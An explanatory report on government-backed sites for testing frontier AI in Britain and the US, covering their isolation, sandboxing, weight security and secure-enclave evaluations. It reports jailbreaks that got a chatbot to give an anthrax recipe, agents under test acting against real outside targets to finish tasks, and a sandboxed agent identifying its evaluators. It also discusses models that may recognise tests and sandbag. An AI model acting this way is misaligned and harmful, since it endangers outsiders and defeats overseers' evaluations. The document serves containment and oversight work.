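# Government-approved sites for testing advanced AI: how they are isolated and who supervises them

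## What a government-approved AI test site is

A test site for advanced AI is the premises, equipment, networks, staff and rules an organization uses to test a model, whoever owns the premises and equipment. AI companies run such sites for their own products. Since 2023, public agencies, first in Britain and the United States, have also tested the most capable models, often before public release and sometimes with the protections against misuse switched off. Today, "government-approved" mostly means that a developer and a public agency have signed a voluntary agreement and the agency tests the model on agreed terms. It usually doesn't mean that anyone has inspected the premises and issued a license.

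### Models, weights, agents and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Many recent ones belong to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series. A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. A test site therefore has to guard the weights against theft, as well as prevent the model from causing harm outside the site.

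An agent is a model set up to act over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. A person has to act on a chatbot's answer, but an agent can run a program or send a message itself, so its mistakes during a test can affect people outside the test. Agents are also harder to grade. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gave the example of an agent booking a flight. The agent could make a huge mistake along the way and still pass a check of the final booking. Only the full sequence of its steps would reveal the mistake.

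An evaluation is a planned test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a model that completes a task has shown conclusively that it can do at least that much. A failure does not establish a limit on the model's ability, because the testers may have phrased the task badly, allowed too little time, or left out a tool that a determined attacker would have. A score is also less informative about tasks unlike those in the test. If a model solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles, testers can predict how it will do on other puzzles drawn from the same set, but they know much less about how it would do against a company's real network.

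### Why testers ask for models with safeguards removed

Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block others. These safeguards interfere with capability tests. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it could have given a correct explanation.

Attackers can get past a model's refusals. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes the red team, a group that simulates attacks, at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. The team got one chatbot to give a recipe for anthrax after it had first refused, and took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. An official assessing the worst a model could do in an attacker's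 hands must therefore assume that the attacker gets past its refusals. The same is true if the model is stolen, because someone who has the weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Here too, developers "frequently provide" models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

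Testing a model with its safeguards off overstates what an ordinary customer could do with the product on sale, because the tested model is more dangerous. To measure what a customer could do, testers have to run the tests again with the safeguards on. Isolation also matters more with the safeguards off. If the model will not refuse to attack a server, one protection for real servers within reach is gone, and the test site has to compensate for it.

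### Two meanings of "sandbox"

In computing, a sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. The most closed sandboxes are air-gapped, meaning they have no network connection to the outside. Others allow some outbound access, which lets the test environment send data to outside systems or act on them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access in some of its hacking tests, to match the tools a real attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI tightened the controls after one of several incidents in 2026 in which agents under test acted against real targets.

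A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement that lets a firm try a product under a regulator's supervision. The European Union's AI Act uses "sandbox" in this sense. For example, a bank might test a program that scores loan applications on a few thousand real customers while the regulator watches. Unlike a technical sandbox, which isolates a program, a regulatory sandbox is meant to put the product in contact with real customers and does not require technical isolation. The announcement of a government "AI sandbox" therefore doesn't show whether a dangerous agent could get out of it.

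### Evaluations and high-stakes demonstrations

A high-stakes demonstration is a run staged to show decision-makers what a system can do, or that it is safe, where a failure could harm outsiders or the result will drive a major decision. It may involve the same technical work as an evaluation. For example, testers are running an evaluation if they have an agent try to break into a mock power company 200 times and record how often it succeeds. The same test becomes a demonstration if they run it once in front of ministers who will then decide whether to restrict the model, or if they run it against a real utility's network.

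One successful break-in during a demonstration proves that the agent can break in, at least under those conditions, but one run without misbehavior doesn't prove that the agent is safe. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of fifty will most likely behave well in a single demonstration, and the organizers may have picked the task they expected to go smoothly. An audience also gives the staff a reason to continue a run they would otherwise have stopped. Yet the official descriptions of CAISI's and AISI's work contain no separate rules for demonstrations.

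### CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and by October 2026 had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its published work uses the initials CAISI.

In May 2026, the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, its partners since 2024, had renegotiated theirs. Every major US frontier developer had by then joined the voluntary program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements provide for testing before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. According to NIST, they also support testing in classified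 environments.

CAISI's remit is narrower than that last provision suggests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It coordinates with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on the rest. The mandate does not empower CAISI to demand a model, delay or forbid a release, or license anyone's premises. When the five agreements were in place, the center still lacked permanent legal standing. Members of Congress had drafted bills to provide it, but none had passed.

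It can, however, test a model whose weights are public without anyone's consent. NIST's list of publications includes assessments of several Chinese models of this kind, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The list also includes an agreement with the General Services Administration to support the evaluation of AI when federal agencies buy it. That work concerns whether a product suits government use and is separate from the testing of unreleased frontier models.

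In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out a new executive order, though internal testing continued, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center was still publishing some material in November. NIST's list for that month includes work on GLM-5.3, a model that Z.ai released in August, and a set of practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. AP's report that month that the center had stopped publishing its research was therefore too strong. The center is small, with $10 million a year in funding, and has no permanent director.

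The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce is a committee of experts with no premises of its own. CAISI's predecessor formed it in November 2024 with members from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST, more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. CAISI chairs the group, and evaluators from across the government may join its tests. The case for this arrangement is that a state can test models using knowledge that private firms lack. For example, a chemist without a clearance may not know which of a model's answers about a weapon is dangerous. The AI Security Institute made this argument for state testers in general in 2024, saying they have a unique ability to build national security information into their evaluations.

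### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of the British government. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, and it has priority access to public supercomputers. AP estimates that the budget of its American counterpart, CAISI, is about an eighth of AISI's. AISI focuses on frontier models, meaning those likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability. It tests leading models before and after release for hacking and other misuse, the strength of their safeguards, and their ability to act on their own and evade control.

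The institute's red team works in a government building on Parliament Square in London. The institute also runs its own computing environment for dangerous tests. In August 2026 it paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. On October 1 it announced that it could resume most of its testing after a first round of security work, supported by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not approve or ban models (Eastern Eye, *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*). It passes its findings to the developer, which can then strengthen the safeguards. The institute has never offered its results as certificates. techUK (2024), the British technology trade body, reported that AISI meant its evaluations as early warnings of harm, not as verdicts that a system is "safe" or "unsafe". In October 2026 the institute repeated in *Towards technical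 best practice for frontier AI development* that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

AISI also has no legal power to compel access to models and depends on the goodwill of the companies, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Events in 2026 support their point. In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. By September, AISI said, Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to the later Mythos 5.1, and the press reported that the White House was asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was done. In October, Britain's AI minister announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including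 Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The minister did not name every model being tested.

### The Energy Department's testbeds and MITRE's sandbox

The US Department of Energy has dedicated AI testbeds at seven of its national laboratories. Researchers mostly use them to try out new processors and memory designs, on systems ranging from one chip to hundreds of linked computers. According to the department's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*, laboratory teams also use them to attack AI models in search of weaknesses, and the department has systems for every class of information it handles, up to classified data. In a memorandum signed with the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy (2024) said it could test AI for national security threats as well as for robustness. Of the American facilities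 described so far, these testbeds are the most likely place for a test involving nuclear secrets. The department's public account of them does not name the models its teams have attacked, so it does not show how much frontier testing they do.

Utilities, grid operators and their suppliers use a newer platform at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Mjölnir AI Testbed, to test models they are considering. They upload the models, run attacks on them, and compare how easily each one is manipulated or leaks data. The aim is to find out whether outsiders can harm the model and, through it, the grid, whereas a frontier evaluation for hacking ability measures the harm a model could do to others. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* reported the launch in April 2026.

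MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, owns the Federal AI Sandbox in Ashburn, Virginia. It is a shared supercomputer with 248 Nvidia H100 chips, on which agencies build and try out AI for their own work, such as weather modeling or simpler systems for paying benefits. It does not fit either of the usual meanings of "sandbox" well. MITRE (2026) describes it as secure and approved for controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive government data below classified. That approval concerns data protection. Agencies may train and evaluate general models there, but MITRE does not mention testing unreleased frontier models or containing dangerous agents.

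### What "approved" amounts to

None of these accounts, American or British, describes a site built to contain frontier models and licensed by a public authority for that purpose. The closest candidates are the classified systems at the national laboratories. They are meant to protect secrets from spies and careless staff, and even if they do that well, they may or may not be able to contain an AI agent that is trying to escape.

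Under a license, the authority would set conditions for the premises in advance, inspect them, and close them if the operator fell short. The present agreements are voluntary and apply to models, and the developer decides whether to hand one over at all. The US government has added to this arrangement without making it compulsory. Executive Order 14409 created the label "covered frontier model" for models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold, and on August 3, 2026, the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It did not release the document, the measures testers would use, or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

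When a company describes a test as government-approved, the government may have agreed to examine the model or cleared a computer to hold sensitive files. Neither approval means the government has found that the site could contain the model if the test went wrong.

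## Deciding what the site must contain

A planner who receives a test proposal has to ask what could cross the site's boundary and what would stop it. The model could act on people and systems outside. Thieves or spies could steal the model or something that helps them copy it. The developer and the government could each learn the other's secrets. Protection against one of these dangers may do little about the others. For example, an air gap keeps an agent away from strangers' servers but doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a copy of the weights.

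### Harm outside, theft and disclosure

How much harm a model can do outside the site depends mostly on what it can reach, but the task matters too. Nearly impossible tasks seem to push models toward solutions that break the rules, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published after agents under test acted against real people that July. AISI has since added checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way. Planners also have to check the names of fictional targets. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability for developers, found that a company name it had invented matched a real website. It now wants to repeat the check before each run, because someone may have registered the name since the last one (*Addressing Recent Incidents*).

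A planner concerned with theft can start from the list of risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). This report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, draws on 39 experts and uses three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access lets them see some of the model's internals or retrain it on their own data. White-box access gives them the weights, the design and the training data. More access allows a better test but gives a thief more to steal. Even black-box access carries some risk, because someone who can send enough prompts can train an imitation on the answers.

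Some losses begin with a mistake or happen after the test, when a tester's account may still be open. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues focused on human attackers and human error and did not cover government testers, so a public agency can use their list to guard against theft but needs other sources for other risks.

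Secrets can also pass between the developer and the government, even when no outsider gets anything. A government chemist testing whether a model can supply a missing step in making a chemical weapon has to put that step into a question or an answer key. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer's staff may be able to read the question and learn which step the government considers decisive. If the developer hands over the weights instead, government staff hold its most valuable property.

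### The containment papers of 2016 and 2017

Researchers wrote down requirements for such a site long before governments had one. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability at most cognitive tasks. Testers have to run such a system to learn whether it is dangerous, but running it may itself be dangerous.

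Their example is a system trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have used bugs in the game to run their own code, which lets them set the score to the largest number the game can store. A capable system might do the same. It might then find another bug that lets it run code on the computer hosting the game, because that would raise the score further. It would then have escaped from the game onto a server, although nobody had given it a hostile aim.

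The authors wanted a container for such systems to do six things:

- Block unintended channels in and out. The internet is the obvious one, but the authors also mention radio interference, deleted files left on a disk, and anything the system stores from one test to the next.
- Protect the logs, so that researchers see what the system really computed.
- Support automatic checks, called tripwires, that shut the system down if it leaves its bounds. The system must not be able to remove them or study them in detail.
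- Make runs repeatable, so that researchers can reproduce odd behavior and examine it.
- Allow a secure reset that returns the hardware to a clean state.
- Keep simultaneous tests from passing information to each other.

An air gap meets only part of this list. It reduces the number of channels, but Babcock and colleagues pointed out that it does not protect the test data or the hardware from tampering. Developers may also reconnect a machine to get around a technical problem. Babcock and colleagues therefore recommended several different layers of protection, so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole container.

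A year later, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, described how much different levels of containment would burden researchers. Light containment, such as a firewall or a virtual machine (a software imitation of a complete computer), is convenient and takes few resources. Medium containment adds a noticeable but bearable burden, such as live supervision from outside the system, with drills to test the supervisors. Heavy containment should hold even a superintelligent system but makes it much less useful, for example by letting it answer only a few yes-or-no questions.

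The paper predicted that competing developers would reject heavy containment because it would slow them down. The paper also warned that if a container got in researchers' way too often, someone would eventually break a vital part of it to get the work done. It advised hiding information about the container and the staff from the system, and predicted that a laboratory with a working prototype would attract spies. It did not discuss secrets between a developer and a government.

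### What later practice has confirmed and overtaken

The requirement to keep tests apart has held up well. During AISI's July 2026 incident, agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on a public website. The 2016 paper was mainly about hidden channels in shared hardware, whereas these agents used the open internet. The prediction about commercial pressure also looks right. Irregular usually has about 48 to 72 hours to finish a set of tests that includes thousands of simulations, which leaves little time for heavy containment.

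The paper also listed aims that many capable systems would probably develop whatever their task, such as taking control of the test environment and copying themselves to other computers. AISI's findings fit the Mario example better. Its agents acted against outsiders to finish a puzzle, but none tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. Planners therefore can't assume that an agent given a harmless task will act harmlessly.

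In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues pictured the whole AI inside the container. In tests that use Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, the model runs elsewhere and only its commands run in the sandbox. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, this improves security because everything inside the sandbox starts with a command from the software outside. But if the model is on the developer's servers, the tester doesn't control the computation that Babcock and colleagues wanted to record and repeat.

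This arrangement also leaves a gap in the sandbox's network rules. Some developers let their models search the web or run code on the developer's own servers, and disconnecting the sandbox does not disable those tools. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, advises users in its guide *Isolation Levels* to treat such tools as network access and to leave them off in high-risk tests unless the test is about them.

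The most outdated advice in the 2017 guidelines is to hide information from the system. It relied on researchers controlling everything a system learns, but developers now train models on huge amounts of public text. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which staff put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and told it to find out what it could about its deployment. The agent identified AISI, inferred an employee's full name and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Staff tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information.

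Removing every clue that an agent is being tested may not help, because an empty environment also suggests a test. An agent that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse to look less capable. Planners should still keep names and passwords out of reach, since an agent could send them to an outside service, but they shouldn't rely on the agent not knowing it is in a test.

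### Realism or isolation

The conflict between realism and isolation is sharpest in hacking tests. A model that fails without internet access might have succeeded with it, so the developer may release a model that is more dangerous than the test suggested. But giving the model internet access during the test means it can reach real people.

The best argument for internet access is that these tests are meant to show what attackers could do with the model before they get it. Irregular argues that threat scenarios "lose fidelity" without the internet, which undercuts that purpose. Staff could stock a sealed sandbox with tools in advance, but AISI says it is hard to predict which ones a model will need. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the harm after release could be far greater than any harm a single agent causes during a test.

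An open letter with 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for organizations to keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected by default while developing, running or testing them. For models that stay connected, the signatories want permissions to reflect how poorly anyone can predict a model's behavior, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). In July, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quoted security experts who doubted that standard network restrictions were still enough for the models best at hacking.

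Outsiders also never agreed to take part in the test. The rarity of incidents gives them limited protection, because testers run so many simulations. Irregular says incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release.

The case for isolation is stronger as a starting point. AISI opened the whole internet so that agents could fetch tools, but staff can often meet that need by allowing a few download sites. Irregular's argument for realism doesn't apply to its own incident, because the test was supposed to run offline and a setup error connected it to the internet, according to OpenAI (2026). Neither Irregular's post nor AISI's incident report gives a figure for how much a model's score falls without internet access. A planner could measure the difference by running the same test without access and then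 with limited access.

Testers can also make the isolated site itself more realistic. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI moved on from public capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver hunts for a hidden piece of data. It built its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive software. A range can't reproduce everything on the internet, but it gives the agent a realistic target.

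Official advice has moved in the same direction. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for organizations that train and test highly capable agents. The agencies recommend keeping a strict list of permitted addresses and routing all necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the agencies' term for AI).

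### AISI's guidance on fitting the sandbox to the test

AISI published a sandboxing protocol with its toolkit a year before the incident. Under the protocol, testers choose tooling, host isolation and network isolation separately. Tooling covers which tools the agent gets and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the agent from breaking out of the sandbox into the computer that runs it, and network isolation limits which outside systems it can contact. A senior person responsible for the risk settles these choices with the technical lead, case by case. AISI's later Engineering Playbook also advises testers to match containment to the risk of the work.

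The separation is useful because tests have different requirements. A written question-and-answer test can run without tools. A test of whether an agent can escape its sandbox needs very strong host isolation, and AISI offers virtual machines for high-risk work of this kind.

Someone still has to reassess what the site must contain when the models change. In July 2026, AISI's host isolation held, but its network setting caused a problem. AISI had judged that setting acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit it quickly enough. All its other evaluations already had finer network controls. AISI staff must now justify internet access each time.

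### Three tests worked through

In August 2026 OpenAI said it would review its arrangements with outside testers, including the scope of the test, requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, isolation, passwords and other credentials, monitoring, the conditions for stopping, and whom to notify if something goes wrong. A planner can review the same points for any proposed test.

In a hacking test, an agency checks whether a new model, with its safeguards off, can break into a simulated company's network. The main danger is to outsiders, so the sandbox starts with no internet access, and staff copy in the tools or allow particular download sites. The instructions should specify what is out of bounds. AISI's instructions in July listed some systems as off limits but included no rules for using the internet. The weights can stay with the developer, but the site has to guard the transcripts,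 which may contain working attacks, and its login keys for the model.

A test that uses classified weapons knowledge needs almost the opposite. The model only has to answer written questions, so it needs no tools or internet access and can do little direct harm to outsiders. The main danger is disclosure. The developer's staff must not see the questions or the graded answers, so the test can't run on the developer's ordinary servers. The weights can go to a classified government computer, or the model and the questions can go into a secure enclave, protected hardware in which neither owner sees the other's secret. Moving the weights to a government computer also makes theft a serious danger, and someone has to confirm afterwards that no copy remains. The parties also need to agree on what the developer will learn. A full list of right and wrong answers could give away the classified knowledge,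 but the developer needs enough detail to fix the model.

The third proposal is a demonstration in which officials watch an agent work on its own for many hours, for example writing new software for a mock tax office. Longer runs are more dangerous. Irregular's incidents usually happened late in a run, often hundreds of steps in, when an audience may have stopped paying attention. For high-risk runs, METR recommends that a person review the agent's actions live and end the run if it goes beyond its scope. That person needs stop authority, meaning the right and the means to end the run at once, and should not be the person presenting the demonstration.

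Observers also create a risk. Babcock and colleagues warned that a system's messages could reach people who don't understand the significance of an action such as plugging something in. Officials should therefore not carry out the agent's requests or connect their own devices. They also need logs that the agent can't alter and the results of any rehearsals, including any failures.

The table sets out the requirements for each test. The entries are inferences from the guidance above and are not any agency's rules.

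| | Hacking test | Classified weapons questions | Long demonstration before officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Harm to outsiders | Disclosure between government and developer | Harm to outsiders; a misleading impression |
| Tools | Command line and hacking tools | None | Only what the job needs |
| Sandbox's internet access | None by default; named download sites if justified | None | None by default; named addresses if justified |
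| Host | A new virtual machine for each run | Classified computer or secure enclave | Virtual machine with no link to officials' devices |
| Weights | With the developer | On the classified computer or in the enclave; no copies left afterwards | With the developer |
| Other secrets | Login keys, transcripts of attacks | Questions, answer key, graded answers | Login keys, anything confidential on screen |
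| Supervision | Live monitoring and a person with stop authority | Staff with security clearances | Live human review and a person with stop authority |
| Before the run | Check target names and that the task is solvable | Agree on what the developer will learn | Agree on stop conditions; rehearse and keep every result |

A full air gap for the hacking test would rule out running the model remotely on the developer's servers, because the test site needs a connection to them even if the sandbox has none. The developer would have to either deliver the weights to the site, which gives thieves another place to steal them from, or host the whole test on its own premises.

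## Choosing where the test runs and who holds the model

Where a test runs largely determines whose secrets are at risk. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the usual choice, in which either the evaluator hands over its questions or the developer hands over its model weights.

The table compares four arrangements. The entries on cost and failure are partly inferences from the cases described below.

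| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the questions | Time and computing | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts, agency connects remotely | Developer | Agency and developer | Quick; the developer supplies the computers | Questions leak into training data; the developer restricts the test |
| Agency uses its own environment | Developer, or both if the agency gets a copy | Agency, and the developer if the model stays on its servers | The agency builds and maintains a secure site | Isolation falls behind the models; thieves have a second copy to steal |
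| Contractor supplies the test range | Usually the developer | Contractor and usually the developer | Days, if the range already exists | Each party assumes that another has checked the setup |
| Weights move to a classified network | Developer and government | Cleared staff | Months the first time; a large secure computer | The test comes too late; a copy stays behind |

### The developer hosts the test

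The agency's staff send questions to the model over the internet and read its answers. This is the quickest arrangement because the developer already has the model running. But the developer can read the questions, because they arrive on its servers as ordinary text.

Developers can promise not to record test questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) accept in *Double Blind Evals* that such promises have long kept outside questions confidential, but warn that questions could still slip into later training data by accident. They cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models. Leaked questions can make a model look more capable in a safety test than it is, if it has seen the answers, or safer than it is, if it has learned to refuse those particular questions.

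The developer also controls what the agency can do. A company that hosts an audit can limit who carries it out, when and from where, according to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a page on the British government's website about software made by the nonprofit OpenMined. The page adds that a company offering only a programming interface can turn down an unusual test because supporting it would cost too much. OpenMined promotes a rival method, so it has a reason to stress these drawbacks.

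### The agency uses its own environment

An agency can run the sandbox, tools and logs itself while the model stays on the developer's servers. The agency then controls what an agent can reach, but the developer can see everything the model receives. The agency needs either a copy of the weights or special hardware to keep the developer from seeing its test questions.

Private weights are harder to obtain than published ones. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that it could keep its test questions secret. Evaluators do sometimes work directly with weights, for example to study a model's internal activity, but they tend to have close ties to the developer or work for it.

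A copy also needs expensive computers. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding a one-terabyte model would take at least 13 of them. The agency would need several such sets to run many tests at once.

Keeping the site secure also takes work, which delayed AISI's riskiest hacking tests in 2026. An agency that also holds the model's weights has to protect them as well as the developer does. RAND, an American research organization, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief can take a less secure copy however well the original is protected.

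### A contractor supplies the range

A contractor such as Irregular already has simulated networks and people who know how to run them, which helps meet developers' short deadlines. The weights can stay with the developer, but the contractor sees the questions and transcripts, so an agency could give it classified material only if its staff and computers were cleared to handle it.

The main weakness is divided responsibility, as when a setup error connected OpenAI's supposedly offline test at Irregular to the internet. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report on protecting model weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, but knowing how to prevent theft doesn't prevent configuration mistakes. The contract should therefore name the person who confirms, before each run, that the network is closed.

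### The weights move to a classified network

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. By Anthropic's account, the company put a version of Claude in a top secret computing environment, where government specialists checked whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The agency later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's engineers were allowed to see, so they could improve the product without seeing the classified questions. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had used the list to develop a filter that told worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

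The best-documented physical transfer of weights took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In early 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. That May, OpenAI's representatives arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of its o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August 28 the model was running on a classified network for researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

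OpenAI delivered o3's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory for research, such as studying how plutonium ages, and not to test whether the model was dangerous. The laboratory had, however, worked with OpenAI to assess the reasoning of an earlier model, o1. The installation shows that a developer will deliver weights to a classified site when it trusts the customer. Neither the laboratory nor Vox says who can read the weight files or how OpenAI could get them back.

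It also took more than half a year from the announcement to the model's use on the classified network, which is far too long for a test that has to finish before a product's release. Moving Venado, which has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processors, to the classified network cut off a number of scientific projects that had been using it. Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers partly for that reason.

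Later deliveries to a machine already in place should take less time. The Department of Energy makes its testbeds available to several other agencies, so CAISI might not have to build its own classified computer. For now, moving the weights makes sense mainly when the test questions are too secret to send anywhere else.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave could allow testing without handing over either the questions or the weights. It is a protected part of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip can also prove to outsiders which software it is running.

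The proof starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of each layer of software, called a hash, which changes if the software changes. The chip then signs the hashes, and the signed report is called an attestation.

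Before sending any data, each user compares the fingerprints with those of software they have inspected or trust. The user also includes a fresh random number in the request so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. If the source code is public and always produces an identical program, outsiders can rebuild the program and check the fingerprints themselves.

Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, outputs who has more and deletes everything. Each checks that the enclave is running only this program, then sends in a balance.

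A model test is harder because the programs themselves may contain trade secrets. The procedure in *Double Blind Evals* has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and any code for analyzing the answers.
2. One party starts the enclave, usually on rented cloud computers, and pays for it. That party can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
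3. Both parties request an attestation and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can provide a mock version of its model or questions for the other to work with.
5. Both upload their secret material and code. Either may black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
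7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand.

When the enclave stops, the chip destroys the temporary key that encrypted its memory.

### From a five-question trial to Gemini

OpenMined tried an early version with staff from AISI and Anthropic in 2024. In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2, a small model that had long been public, and five rows from a set of biology questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, computing the answers and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call. The encryption slows the chips by less than 5%, so lawyers and code reviewers are likely to cause more delay than the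 hardware.

The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Google DeepMind let two outside groups test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, in an enclave on a single H100. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used unpublished questions from the benchmark organization MLCommons on subjects including weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content in a local context. Neither group could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

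CAISI has started to study the same approach. On March 27, 2026, it signed a research agreement with OpenMined on testing AI when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the work will use OpenMined's software and inform voluntary standards. It names no developer or model, and CAISI did not take part in the Gemini trial. The agreement doesn't mean that the US government already tests frontier models this way.

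### What an enclave cannot guarantee

An enclave replaces trust in the other party with trust in the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider. The protection holds if those two companies don't work together against the user. In the Gemini trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that verified the attestation. AVERI accepted this setup even though some of the model's code was proprietary and AVERI could not inspect all of it. The evaluators were much better protected than if they had sent their questions to Google in the usual way, but they still had to trust Google to some extent.

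Someone with physical access to the chip could also steal its keys. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that attackers have extracted keys from such hardware, and that a valid signature doesn't show whether its key was stolen. The article describes a system from the company OPAQUE that keeps weights encrypted until the receiving computer proves that it meets the developer's conditions, and lets the developer withdraw access later. This would suit weights sent to a government site, but the developer's protection is weakest against physical attacks, and the government would own the building and the machines.

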